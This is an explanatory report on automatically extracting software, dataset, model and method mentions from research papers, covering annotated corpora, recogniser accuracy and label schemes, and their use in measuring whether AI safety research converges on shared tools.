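# Automated extraction of software, dataset and method mentions from research papers, and its use to measure convergence in AI safety

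## What is counted, and how a name becomes a count

Most research papers use things their authors did not make, such as a statistics package, a dataset, a trained model or a procedure from someone else's article. Authors tend to name these things in the text, often without a formal citation, so citation indexes record only part of this use. Since the early 2010s, researchers who study science quantitatively have been writing programs that search the full text of papers for such names. The programs produce a table that matches papers with tools, which researchers can use to count how many papers in a field use a given tool and whether that number is growing.

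The same kind of count could help show whether AI safety papers are converging, that is, coming to use the same tools and methods over time. AI safety is the field that works on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Suppose that in one year a hundred papers on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) rely on sixty different code libraries, most of them written for a single paper, and that three years later seventy papers in a hundred use one of the same two libraries. In the table, a few names would account for a growing share of the papers, and fewer names would appear only once. Formulas such as the sum of the squared shares summarize this change in one number. Subfields might also begin to overlap, with people who test models for dangerous abilities using the same models and benchmarks as people who study models' internals.

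A funder judging how mature the field is would want to know whether papers are converging on the same instruments, mainly because shared instruments make results comparable. If two teams measure honesty with different benchmarks on different models and get different answers, it is hard to tell whether they disagree. Convergence alone would still be weak evidence of maturity. Many papers may use the same model because its weights are free and it fits on a single graphics card, and a field can settle early on a poor benchmark.

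### From a sentence to a count

Here is an invented sentence of the sort that might stand in an interpretability paper:

> We ran activation patching on GPT-2 small with TransformerLens and scored the patched model on TruthfulQA.

The sentence is made up, but the four things it names exist. TransformerLens is a software library for inspecting and altering the internal activations of language models. GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and anyone may download its weights. TruthfulQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Activation patching is a method in which the experimenter copies internal activations from one run of a model into another and watches how the output changes, to find out which parts of the network matter.

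This report distinguishes mentions, entities and artifacts. A *mention* is a stretch of text that names or refers to a piece of software, a dataset, a model or a method; the example sentence has four. An *entity* is the single tool, dataset, model or method that mentions refer to, even when they spell its name differently. If "transformer-lens" appears in another paper, it is a new mention of the same entity. An *artifact* is a stored form of the entity, such as a code repository, a package, a dataset file or a model checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). Activation patching is an entity without a single artifact, because many people have implemented it separately.

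A program first needs the paper's text. This is fairly easy to get for AI papers, because so many are on the preprint server arXiv, which distributes their LaTeX source files. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) points to corpora such as unarXive that convert these files into over a million plain-text documents. Elsewhere, papers are often available only as PDFs, and software has to reconstruct the sentences from the page layout. The program can miss a mention if "TransformerLens" is hyphenated across a line break or a table comes out scrambled.

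*The INRIA DataLake* (Foppiano, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for HAL, the French national repository. Every day the system fetches new PDFs, converts them into structured text with the parser GROBID and extracts software mentions. Authors and librarians can then accept or reject each mention, and the system forwards the accepted ones to Software Heritage, an archive of source code. It processed around 220,000 documents in about five weeks from 1 January 2026. The paper evaluates only speed and robustness, and leaves to future work how much parsing errors harm the extraction.

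A recogniser then marks the mentions in the text and gives each a type. On the invented sentence, a good recogniser returns "activation patching" as a method, "GPT-2 small" as a model, "TransformerLens" as software and "TruthfulQA" as a dataset. A worse one might mark "GPT-2" and drop "small". Developers train and score recognisers on a gold standard, a set of texts that people have labelled by hand. *SoMeSci* (Schindler and Dietze, 2021) provides one for software, with 3,756 mentions from 1,367 articles in a biomedical archive, along with any version, developer or web address given. A simpler method is enough for finding names from a known list. *Assessing the impact of Open Research Information Infrastructures* (2026) tracks a family of scientific databases by splitting each paper into sentences, keeping those that contain data-related keywords and searching them for the database names.

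The next step is to judge whether a paper reports using the software, dataset or method, or only mentions it. For example, "TransformerLens does not support this architecture" names the software but does not report using it.

Entity resolution then groups the mentions that refer to the same entity. Authors also write GPT-2 small as "gpt2" or "GPT-2 (124M)", and TransformerLens used to be called EasyTransformer. *The software space of science* (2026) reports that a clustering algorithm reduced 1.12 million distinct strings to 97,600 entities in CZ Software Mentions, a dataset that draws on some 20 million articles. Some pairs, such as "Scikit-learn" and "sklearn", clearly belong together, but whether GPT-2 small and the largest GPT-2 are one entity or two depends on what the person counting wants to know.

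An artifact link connects a paper or a mention to a stored artifact, such as the code repository for TransformerLens, the checkpoint for GPT-2 small or the file of questions for TruthfulQA. The last step is counting, and the sensible unit for measuring convergence is the paper, so a paper that repeats "TransformerLens" fifteen times adds only one to that tool's total. The invented sentence adds one to each of four totals.

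A count can be no more accurate than the least accurate stage that produces it, because the other stages cannot correct that stage's errors. If the PDF parser garbles a name, even a perfect recogniser cannot recover it. Entity resolution likewise cannot correct a wrong judgement about whether a paper used the software, dataset or method it names.

*The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) tested whether software that many other projects depend on is also cited more in the literature. Two reasonable ways of linking repositories to publications gave different results. Pairing repositories with the papers that name them gave 137 cases and a correlation of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Pairing them with the publications declared in each repository gave 1,067 cases and a correlation of 0.13, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.19.

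### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose annotators find 50 true mentions in a set of interpretability papers. A recogniser run on the same papers marks 40 stretches of text, 32 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of the marked mentions that are right: 32/40 = 0.80.

Recall is the share of the true mentions that the recogniser marked: 32/50 = 0.64.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / (0.80 + 0.64) = 0.71.

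The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is, so a program needs both good precision and good recall to get a high F1. The example's scores of 0.80 and 0.64 come from Howison's 2016 grant proposal, *Improving the visibility of scholarly software work*, which lists them for a rule-based program by Duck and colleagues that looked for software names in the literature. The proposal also lists a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.43 for a program by Pan and colleagues, meaning that few of its detections were wrong but it missed more than half of what it was looking for. Those scores work out to an F1 of 0.59.

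False alarms inflate the count of a tool's users, while misses lower it. An F1 score alone does not show which is happening.

Recognisers are scored on mentions, but convergence is measured by counting papers. Paper-level recall, the share of the papers using a tool that end up in its count, can be higher than mention-level recall because catching one mention is enough. If a paper names TransformerLens three times and the recogniser has an independent 0.64 chance of catching each mention, it catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.36³, or about 0.95. Real misses are not independent, though, because a recogniser that fails on an unfamiliar name will probably fail on it throughout the paper.

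### Why reference lists are not enough

If authors cited their tools the way they cite articles, reference lists would provide the counts and most of this machinery would be unnecessary. Howison and Bullard (2016), in *Software in the scientific literature*, checked by hand how often biologists do this. They randomly selected 90 research articles published from 2000 to 2010, 30 from each of three bands of journals grouped by impact factor, and searched the main text, captions, reference lists and supplements. They found 286 mentions of software across 59 of the 90 articles (65%).

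| How the authors referred to the software | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of a publication | 105 | 37% |
| Citation of a user manual | 6 | 2% |
| Reference-list entry with only a project name or website | 15 | 5% |
| Like a laboratory instrument, usually with maker and place in brackets | 53 | 19% |
| Web address in the text or a footnote | 13 | 5% |
| Name only | 90 | 31% |
| Not even a name | 4 | 1% |

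The share of these mentions that count as formal citations depends on which categories are included. Citations to formal publications make up 37% of the mentions, and reference-list entries of any kind make up 44%, which leaves 56% with no entry in a reference list. Later writers have grouped the categories differently, so they report different figures for the same study. Howison himself, in the grant proposal, classes 37% as formal and 63% as informal.

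The results were worse for versions. The 286 mentions cover 182 distinct pairs of software and article, and a version was given for only 28% of them. Howison and Bullard could find the stated version for 10 of the 182 pairs, or 5%. (The same figures imply about 1.6 mentions per tool per article, so a recogniser that misses one mention often has no other to find.) For an AI model, the equivalent of a version is the exact checkpoint, and "GPT-2" without a size could mean any of four checkpoints.

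Citation habits do not seem to have improved much since. In *Don't mention it*, Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues (2024) sorted mentions from papers published in 2016 or later into the same categories, 66 from one automatically built dataset and 63 from another. Mentions that gave only a name made up 30% of the first sample and 51% of the second, and citations of a publication made up about 30% of each. The samples are small and the annotators agreed only moderately on the categories, so the most these results support is that there is no sign of improvement. Even a proper citation may be missing from an index. Mockus cites work by Schindler and colleagues in which Semantic Scholar, a large index of papers, silently dropped 22.9% of direct references to software.

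All of this comes from biology and medicine. Machine-learning papers tend to cite the paper that introduced a model or benchmark, so bare names are probably rarer in that field for models and benchmarks than for code libraries, though this is a guess. A citation of the TruthfulQA paper may refer only to its argument about truthfulness, so a person or program still has to read the sentence to tell whether the benchmark's questions were run.

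Identifying mentions by hand is slow and not fully reliable. When two coders first compared their work for the biology study, they agreed on 68.2% of the mentions in the articles that had any. Their most difficult disagreements were over whether a sentence referred to a piece of software or to the abstract scientific model behind it. "Activation patching" presents the same problem, because the name refers to both an idea and several people's code. Druskat and colleagues report that 36 paid student assistants worked for two years on Softcite, a hand-labelled collection of 4,093 software mentions. A sample of 90 papers would also be far too small to detect convergence. The biology sample contained 146 different pieces of software, most of them in a single article, and the most popular appeared in only four. Detecting trends in a distribution like that takes thousands of papers, so the extraction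 has to be automated.

No program that works only on the text can count software that authors used but did not mention. If they ran TransformerLens and did not write it down, that use is missing from its total. Howison and Bullard considered recording cases where authors had plainly used software but named none, such as an article full of statistics that mentions no statistics package, but decided this was too speculative. Mockus counts PyTorch, the library on which much of machine learning runs, among the infrastructure that is largely invisible in the literature.

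## Recognising software names

A recogniser works best on papers that resemble the annotated papers it was trained on. Counts of software mentions in AI safety papers therefore depend on which fields the training papers come from and what their annotators treated as software. Most of the training material comes from the Softcite, SoMeSci and SoFAIR collections.

### The hand-labelled collections

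Softcite covers the most papers. Its annotators read 4,971 articles, 2,521 from biomedicine and 2,450 from economics, and marked the mentions of software, along with the version, publisher and web address where given. The articles appeared between 2000 and 2010, before PyTorch or any library for inspecting language models existed.

SoMeSci has more kinds of label, but it includes the full text of only 100 of its 1,367 articles. It has just the methods sections of another 480 and single sentences from the remaining 787. Schindler and Dietze chose sentences that contained common software names or announced new software. Annotators gave each mention a type (application, plugin, operating system or programming environment) and a purpose, such as use or creation, and marked any licence or citation. A plugin here is software that works only inside other software, such as the R package ggplot2.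 A Python library such as TransformerLens would presumably count as one too.

Two annotators both labelled a tenth of most of the material to measure agreement. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on applications (an F1 of 0.94 between the two sets of labels) than on plugins (0.72). They also had trouble telling software from algorithms, because authors tend to name a program after the algorithm it runs.

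The SoFAIR project, an international collaboration planned for 2024 and 2025, aimed for a collection that covered more fields. It reports that the resulting collection has over 9,000 software mentions in nearly 500 papers from 18 disciplines. The annotators followed Softcite's guidelines so that developers could combine the two collections. The project's recogniser also has a label for unnamed software, such as "a script in R". These mentions help show that a study used code, but they cannot count towards any particular tool's total.

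None of the three corpora contains many machine learning papers. Softcite has none by design, and SoMeSci draws on PubMed Central, a mainly life sciences archive. SoFAIR averages about 28 papers per discipline, so even if machine learning is one of its 18 disciplines, it has few examples.

A fourth collection, SH-NER, comes closer. In *Beyond Methods and Datasets Entities* (2025), Anjum, Maqbool and Krestel describe how three annotators marked software and hardware in 1,128 papers on natural language processing, all published since 2020. Their examples of software are PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn, which AI safety researchers also use. The selection favours experimental work, though, because the team found 1,000 of the papers by searching for words related to processors and graphics cards, and added only 128 at random. They also removed all tables and reference lists, and dropped papers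 that listed their hardware in a table. Of the five categories they marked, the annotators agreed least on software, with a kappa of 0.81 compared with 0.95 for hardware devices.

| Collection | Papers | Software mentions | Mentions per paper | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softcite | 4,971 | 4,093 | 0.8 | Biomedicine, economics |
| SoMeSci | 1,367 | 3,756 | 2.7 | Mostly life sciences |
| SoFAIR | nearly 500 | over 9,000 | about 18 | 18 disciplines |
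| SH-NER | 1,128 | 2,526 | 2.2 | Natural language processing |

The number of mentions per paper reflects how each team chose its texts more than how much software researchers use. Softcite's figure is low partly because economists seem to name less software. SoMeSci's would probably be higher if the annotators had read every article in full, though the collection also includes sentences chosen because they name software. SoFAIR's figure may be too high. The project's *Software Mention Extraction and Disambiguation*, which documents its recogniser, reports 2,541 occurrences of the most common label in the training part of the collection and 599 in the test part. That label is evidently the software name, and 3,140 names would be about six per paper. The larger total behind SoFAIR's figure may include versions, creators and web addresses.

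### How a recogniser labels a sentence

Suppose a paper contains the words "scored with LM Evaluation Harness 0.4". LM Evaluation Harness is a program that runs language models on benchmarks, and 0.4 is the version number. The recogniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words, numbers, punctuation marks or pieces of longer words. An unfamiliar name such as "TransformerLens" usually becomes several tokens.

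The recogniser then has to give every token one label. The usual scheme has a "begin" and an "inside" label for each kind of thing it looks for, plus a single "outside" label for everything else:

| Token | Label |
|---|---|
| scored | outside |
| with | outside |
| LM | begin software |
| Evaluation | inside software |
| Harness | inside software |
| 0.4 | begin version |

"Begin" is separate from "inside" so that the program can tell two names apart when one directly follows the other. If the program labels "LM" as outside and "Evaluation" as the beginning, it finds only part of the name. Under exact matching, this error counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

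The recogniser chooses the labels using a pretrained encoder, a neural network already trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text. SciBERT (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) is a common choice because it was trained on scientific papers, most of them biomedical. For each token, the encoder computes a vector *h*, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on both the token and the surrounding words. "Harness" therefore gets a different vector in a paper about language models than in one about horses.

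An output layer uses the vector *h* to choose a label. It holds a vector of weights *w* and a constant *b* for each label, and computes a score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*. The probability of a label is exp(*s*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all labels. Some recognisers add a conditional random field, which also scores each pair of neighbouring labels and picks the highest-scoring sequence of labels for the whole sentence. The field learns, for example, that "inside software" does not follow "outside". SoFAIR found that this step slowed processing by 20% to over 40%.

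During training, the program adds up −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability it gave to the annotators' label for each token. It then adjusts the output layer and the encoder to reduce that sum, and repeats this over the training texts. Because the encoder already contains much information about scientific prose before this training, a few thousand labelled mentions are enough to produce a usable recogniser.

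Because the program relies on context, it can find names that no annotator marked. For example, "We analysed the activations with" is a strong hint that a tool comes next. But encoders of this type take at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers split papers into paragraphs or sentences, and the hint has to be in the same piece of text as the name. On a single server, SoFAIR's service handled about 0.3 PDFs a second. At that rate, 10,000 papers would take around nine hours.

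Some kinds of software are harder to find than others. Schindler and Dietze trained an older type of network on SoMeSci as a baseline, and it reached an F1 of 0.83 on names in the test set. When they trained it to give the type of software as well, it found 84% of the applications but only 32% of the plugins. The test set had only 78 plugins, and some of those missed may have been found but labelled as applications. Still, most of the software an AI safety paper would have to name is libraries, so a recogniser with this weakness would miss much of the software that matters for convergence.

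### Why rare mentions lower precision

Most sentences in most papers name no software, which lowers a recogniser's precision but does not affect its recall. If 200 of 10,000 sentences contain one mention each, a recogniser with 94% recall finds 188 of the mentions. If it also wrongly reports one name in 0.5% of the other 9,800 sentences, it adds 49 false names, and its precision is 188/(188 + 49), or about 79%.

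Now give the same recogniser 10,000 sentences of which 5,000 contain a mention. It finds 4,700 and raises 25 false alarms, and its precision is 4,700/4,725, or 99.5%. The program has not changed at all. In general, with *p* for the share of sentences that contain a mention, *r* for recall and *f* for the rate of false alarms in the rest,

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

So a precision score means little unless we know how rare mentions were in the test. In SoMeSci, 2,728 of 47,524 sentences (5.7%) contain a labelled entity, and the formula gives the recogniser in the example a precision of 92%. The published Softcite corpus omits some of the sentences without software. Schindler and Dietze count 3,305 published sentences with software and 13,069 without, so about 20% contain a mention, and the same recogniser would score 98%. In SH-NER, 39% of the sentences contain an entity, because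 the team kept only a random selection of the sentences without one. Precision measured on any of these collections would overstate a program's precision on whole papers.

The effect of false alarms also differs between kinds of AI safety paper. If the tool raises a false alarm on 0.5% of sentences, a conceptual paper of 200 sentences that names no software would get one false name on average. A long experimental paper would get about as many false names per page, mixed in with real ones.

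A recogniser trained only on sentences that mention software tends to find names in sentences that have none, so it helps to include sentences without mentions in the training data. Lopez, Du and colleagues (2021) focused on this problem when building their recogniser in *Mining Software Entities in Scientific Literature*. According to Knoth, Romary and colleagues (2024), in *Making Software FAIR*, the proposal for the SoFAIR project, it relied heavily on negative sampling, which means choosing some of the many sentences without mentions to train on. The proposal, which Lopez co-authored, also claims that the other recognisers were trained only on positive examples. That seems too strong, since SoMeSci includes nearly 45,000 sentences without software to serve as negative examples.

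Another remedy is to discard text that is unlikely to mention software before looking for names. Thuy (2024) used a three-stage system that picks out sentences likely to mention software, finds the names in them, and assigns each name a type. SoFAIR filters whole papers instead. Only 38% of the documents in its own collection, Softcite and SoMeSci combined mentioned any software. The filter finds those documents with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.91, so about 9% of the papers that mention software never reach the recogniser. It processes 39 documents a second, which is much faster than the recogniser.

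### What happened in a large archive

The recogniser behind CZ Software Mentions performs very differently in use than its test scores suggest. In *A large dataset of software mentions in the biomedical literature*, Istrate, Li and colleagues (2022) trained SciBERT on Softcite for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, which means training the program ten times, each time on nine tenths of the texts, and scoring it on the tenth left out. Precision was 0.906, recall 0.939 and F1 0.922.

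They then ran it on PubMed Central, where it marked 14.8 million mentions in the 2.4 million papers licensed for any use. Expert curators checked the 1,000 most frequent names, using five example sentences for each and searching the web when those weren't enough. They judged 79.5% to be software, 16.5% something else and 4% unclear. The software share includes algorithms, which made up 9.5% of the names, so counting software separately from methods would reduce it to 70%.

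Precision was lower for less frequent names. Of the 10,000 most frequent names, 69.66% were software, which implies 68.6% for those ranked from 1,001 to 10,000. The curators also found it hard to decide what counted as software, partly because some online tools consist of a database and a program with the same name. When four curators classified the same 100 names as software or non-software, their kappa was 0.64.

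These percentages are not directly comparable with the test precision of 0.906, because the curators counted names and the test counted mentions. A name with a hundred thousand mentions counts as much in the curators' figure as one with a few dozen. The check also leaves out the rarest names. The top 10,000 account for 61% of the mentions in these papers, and more than a million spellings rank below them. Istrate and colleagues found no close variant for about 390,000 spellings, which they suspect are mostly noise. This matters for measuring convergence because tools that only one or two papers use are also at the bottom of the list. Since the curators saw only what the recogniser had marked, their check does not measure how much it missed.

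These scores date from 2022 or earlier, when fine-tuned SciBERT was the standard method. The recogniser matters mainly because its output is still one of the largest public datasets of software mentions.

### A hand audit of the extracted names

Druskat and colleagues checked this dataset and an older one, CORD-19 Software Mentions, which lists software mentioned in 77,000 papers on the coronavirus. The same recogniser, or two versions of it, probably produced both. For each sampled name, they opened the paper, searched for the exact string and judged whether it referred to software, whether the extracted name was complete and how the authors had cited the software.

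The sample contained 150 mentions from the coronavirus dataset. Four of the researchers separately labelled 50 of these to measure agreement using Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was 0.72 for the layer that records whether a mention is software and how a reader could access it, 0.65 for whether the name was complete, and 0.64 over all the layers.

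Of the 150 mentions, 69 (46%) did not refer to software. The abstract gives 54%, but that is the share that did. With a sample of this size, the true share could easily be eight points higher or lower. In 19.3% of the mentions, the recogniser also failed to get the whole name right. A precision of about 54% is far below the 90.6% that the CZ recogniser scored on Softcite, though the papers and the people judging them were different.

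The second sample was 100 mentions from CZ Software Mentions. Druskat and colleagues drew it from the 6,966 names that the curators had already approved as software, taking one mention per name. Even so, 23 of the 100 were not software, and 7% of the names were incomplete or wrong. Part of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions, since the curators accepted algorithms. Another likely cause is that the curators approved names, while Druskat and colleagues checked what each name meant in a particular paper. The same problem would arise in AI safety with Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Interpretability papers often use "inspect" as a verb, so approving the name once would not establish whether a given mention refers to the software.

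The audit also covered the links from names to code. The coronavirus dataset has no such links. In the other sample, 78 mentions referred to software that could have had a link, and 16 (20.5%) had none. The abstract also reverses this figure, giving 20.5% as the share with links. Another 7 mentions linked to several programs. The remaining 55 each linked to a single program, which was the correct one for 19 mentions and the wrong one for 36, including 9 where the name matched exactly.

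The auditors also recorded licences. They classed 76% of the mentions of closed or academic-only software as poor, meaning that they gave only a name, or a name with the maker and place. Half of the mentions of open-source software cited a publication. The auditors call this result highly preliminary, but it suggests that a count based on citations would favour open-source tools, and that finding closed ones depends more on the recogniser.

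### Scores in unfamiliar papers

Applying an existing recogniser to AI safety papers means using it in a field it was not trained on. Knoth and colleagues report that in tests by Lopez and colleagues, F1 fell by around 20 points in a new scientific domain. More recent tests have found similar drops.

Two of these tests come from SOMD, a competition in which teams build recognisers for the same data. The first round, in 2024, used SoMeSci and had separate tasks for finding software names, finding details such as versions, and linking the details to the names. Thuy's three-stage system came third in the name-finding task with an F1 of 0.68. This task was harder than plain detection because systems also had to identify the type of software.

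*SOMD2025* (Upadhyaya, Otto and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which combined the tasks and added a second phase to test how well the systems generalised. In the first phase, teams trained and tested on SoMeSci. For the second, the organisers sampled other articles from PubMed Central, labelled them with a SciBERT recogniser, and had five students correct the labels. The main score is the average of two F1 values, one for names and details and one for the relations between them. Each F1 gives rare and common classes equal weight.

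The best combined score was 0.89 in the first phase and 0.63 in the second. On names and details alone, the Graz University of Technology team's score fell from 0.90 to 0.68, and that of the Nepalese company EKbana fell from 0.93 to 0.64. The new articles were also mostly biomedical, so a change of field does not explain most of the drop. Equal weighting probably makes the drop look larger than it would be for common software names. But students who start from a machine's labels may overlook what the machine missed, which would make the second-phase scores too high for similar systems.

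*From In-Distribution to Out-of-Distribution* (Mandic, Niess and Kern, 2025) describes the Graz team's network, which was trained to find entities and relations together and won the second phase. After the deadline, the team raised its score for names and details to 0.77. None of the final entries prompted a large language model to find the names, though the University of Aveiro's entry prompted a model to decide the direction and type of each relation. The 2026 round moved on to deciding which names refer to the same software.

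SoFAIR's own results are the newest for plain software names. Knoth and colleagues had expected an F1 above 0.80 across disciplines. The scores came out lower:

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softcite | Softcite | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Softcite and all of SoFAIR | Softcite | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Softcite and SoFAIR | Both | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| SoFAIR | SoFAIR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
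| Softcite and SoFAIR | SoMeSci | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

(The original table for the third row has its labels in the wrong order. The row for 1,584 items must be software names, because the two test sets contain 989 and 595 of them.)

The first row is surprising because the CZ recogniser scored 0.92 on the same collection. Both are fine-tuned BERT-family models, so the difference probably comes more from how each team prepared and divided the texts, for example how many empty sentences it kept, than from the quality of the models. This is a good reason not to rank recognisers by scores from different papers. The last row fits the estimate of 20 points fairly well. The SoFAIR recogniser scored 0.64 on SoMeSci, while Schindler and Dietze's older network, which was trained on SoMeSci, scored 0.83, though the two tests did not use exactly the same sentences.

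Recall is lower than precision in every row. On SoFAIR's mixed disciplines, the recogniser found fewer than half of the names, and about four in five of the names it marked were correct. If AI safety papers gave similar results, the count for most tools would be too low. An F1 between 0.55 and 0.70 seems a reasonable guess for an existing recogniser not trained on AI papers, but nobody seems to have measured it.

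The obvious remedy is more training text from the right field, and SH-NER provides some. Two teams in SOMD 2025 also used language models to write extra training sentences. A two-person team generated new sentences around software names from the training data and gained six points of F1 on names and details. EKbana generated sentences around words that appeared in the second-phase test sentences but not in the training data, and gained nine points on the combined score. In a competition, this comes close to training on the test data. A project that counts tools in a fixed set of papers has those papers from the start, so it could legitimately generate training sentences about TransformerLens and other unfamiliar names in them. Upadhyaya and colleagues leave open whether the method would also work across a change of field.

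## Recognising datasets, models and methods

A recogniser labels datasets, models and methods the same way it labels software, but people find it harder to agree on what it should label. Developers name their software libraries, whereas many AI safety methods have several loose names or none. Linear probing, for example, means training a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to see whether they carry certain information, such as whether a statement is true. One author calls this "linear probing", another writes "linear classifiers on activations", and a third writes only "we fitted a logistic regression to layer 12". Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, has the same problem. The sentence "we paid contractors to draw harmful answers out of the model" describes red teaming without naming it, so a program that looks for names will miss it.

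Model names can be ambiguous. *GSAP-NER* (Otto, Zloch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of BERT, an early language model from Google. "BERT" can refer to one set of trained weights that anyone can run, or to the network design that many sets of weights share.

A model can also have different roles in a study. In the invented sentence about activation patching, GPT-2 small is the object of study. In another paper, GPT-4 might be a tool for grading other models' answers, and in a third its score might appear only as a baseline. A recogniser gives all three mentions the same label. The labels therefore don't show whether half of all interpretability papers share an object of study, such as GPT-2 small, or a measuring instrument, such as GPT-4 used as a grader. In the second case, the papers also share the grader's errors.

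Benchmarks with distinctive names, such as TruthfulQA, are the easiest to recognise. But authors also write "the benchmark" or "our set of harmful prompts", and someone has to decide whether these count as mentions.

### The label schemes

A label scheme lists the types annotators may assign and sets the rules for each. Five hand-labelled or hand-corrected collections of machine learning papers show how much the schemes differ. The figures for the first three come from a comparison by Otto and colleagues, and the last is from *SciNLP* by Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

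| Collection | Texts | Types | Mentions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC | 500 abstracts | Six, including task, method, metric and material | 8,089 | 16 per abstract |
| SciREX | 438 full papers | Task, method, metric, dataset | 156,931 | 358 per paper |
| TDMSci | 2,000 sentences | Task, dataset, metric | 2,937 | 1.5 per sentence |
| GSAP-NER | 100 full papers | Ten | 54,598 | 546 per paper |
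| SciNLP | 60 full papers | Task, model, dataset, metric | 6,429 | 107 per paper |

SciERC covers only abstracts, where authors seldom name their libraries or checkpoints, so it is of little use for counting tools. Its "material" type also mixes datasets with knowledge bases and other resources. SciREX covers full papers, but a program labelled them first and people corrected the result, so some of the program's biases may remain. TDMSci has no entity type for models or methods.

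GSAP-NER makes the finest distinctions. A "model" is something with a name that a reader could in principle run, such as ResNet-50, and a "model architecture" is the design behind it, such as ResNet. "Method" is a broad type for approaches that are not models. A "dataset" is fixed, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a stated date, while a "data source" keeps changing, such as Twitter or Wikipedia in general. GSAP-NER also has types for tasks, citation markers and web addresses.

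The remaining two types are for informal mentions of models and of datasets, such as "our BERT-based model". Informal mentions outnumber named ones in the 100 papers, by 9,838 to 3,898 for datasets and by 8,521 to 5,012 for models. An informal mention cannot by itself add to the count of a particular tool. But annotators may put one label inside another, so they can also mark the "BERT" in "our BERT-based model" as a name.

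Informal mentions explain part of the difference between GSAP-NER's 546 mentions per paper and SciNLP's 107. Excluding informal mentions, citation markers and web addresses still leaves GSAP-NER with about 290. Duan and colleagues told SciNLP's annotators to label only entities with a concrete meaning, and gave them no label for methods. Some methods seem to have been labelled as models instead, since the examples of models include multi-head attention (a component of many networks) and an implementation of decision trees in the statistics language R.

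Neither collection focuses on AI safety. For GSAP-NER, Otto and colleagues chose 50 papers linked to the most downloaded models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face and another 50 at random from machine learning preprints of 2018 to 2022. SciNLP consists of long papers from the main conference on natural language processing. Either collection probably gives a recogniser few training examples of names from interpretability or from tests for dangerous abilities.

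### One sentence under two schemes

The choice of scheme changes the count even if nobody makes a mistake. The invented sentence was:

> We ran activation patching on GPT-2 small with TransformerLens and scored the patched model on TruthfulQA.

On a plain reading of the definitions, annotators would label it as follows:

| Words | GSAP-NER | SciREX |
|---|---|---|
| activation patching | Method | Method |
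| GPT-2 small | Model | Method |
| TransformerLens | No label | No label |
| the patched model | Informal mention of a model | No label |
| TruthfulQA | Dataset | Dataset |

GSAP-NER gives four mentions, one of them a method. SciREX gives three, two of them methods, because it has no separate type for models. TDMSci would give only TruthfulQA. A ranking of the most common "methods" in AI safety could therefore have a language model at the top under one scheme and activation patching under another. Benchmarks cause a similar problem within GSAP-NER itself, since its annotators often labelled them as both a dataset and a task. (Otto and colleagues kept only the dataset label when they trained their recogniser.)

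None of these schemes has a type for software, so detecting mentions of TransformerLens requires a separate recogniser, such as one trained on Softcite or SH-NER. Combining the two outputs then requires a rule for names that both recognisers mark. If the scheme changes partway through a time series, the counts before and after the change are not comparable.

### How well people and programs agree

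For GSAP-NER, three annotators independently labelled the same 14 papers. Otto and colleagues scored each annotator against the others with F1, then trained recognisers on the whole collection. The best recogniser used SciDeBERTa-CS, an encoder trained on computer science papers. A recogniser's answer is an exact match if it has the right type and both ends of the name, and a partial match if it has the right type and overlaps the labelled name.

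| Type | Annotators, exact | Recogniser, exact | Recogniser, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Model | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Task | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Method | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Model architecture | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The recogniser agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other, so a more powerful program would not gain much until people agree on better definitions. Methods score below 0.50 even though they have the most labelled mentions, at 12,826. Those mentions include 6,547 different strings, so each string occurs about twice on average, whereas each distinct model name occurs more than five times. The 15-point gain under partial matching also suggests that many errors with methods concern how much of a phrase belongs to the name, such as whether to label "patching", "activation patching" or "activation patching on attention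 heads".

The low scores for architectures come largely from names such as RoBERTa, which fit both the "model" and "model architecture" labels. Otto and colleagues tried clearer guidelines and more annotator training, but neither solved the problem. Someone counting tools could merge the two labels. That would remove this source of error, but the count would no longer distinguish running a model from borrowing its design.

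As the number of training papers rose from 8 to 80, the scores settled after about 40. This is encouraging for AI safety, because a small team could label 40 papers in full. The team would still have to define the methods clearly enough for two people to mark the same words.

### Prompting a language model

One can ask a general language model to list the names without training a recogniser. The prompt contains definitions of each type, instructions on what to leave out, usually a few correctly labelled sentences, and then the text to be labelled. It also specifies a structured output, such as a list of records that each contain the exact words and a type from a fixed list. Some providers can force the model's answer into such a format. An ordinary program then searches the original text for each extracted string and records its position.

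This last step catches names that are not in the text. A language model can return such names because it writes its answer afresh, whereas a token-by-token recogniser can only label words in the text. Macalaba and Solatorio (2026), in *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature*, report that in their earlier work at the World Bank, models such as Microsoft's Phi-3 occasionally invented or paraphrased dataset names. If the answer contains "Truthful Question Answering benchmark" where the paper has "TruthfulQA", an exact search finds nothing and the mention is lost. A looser search might recover it but would also let through some invented names.

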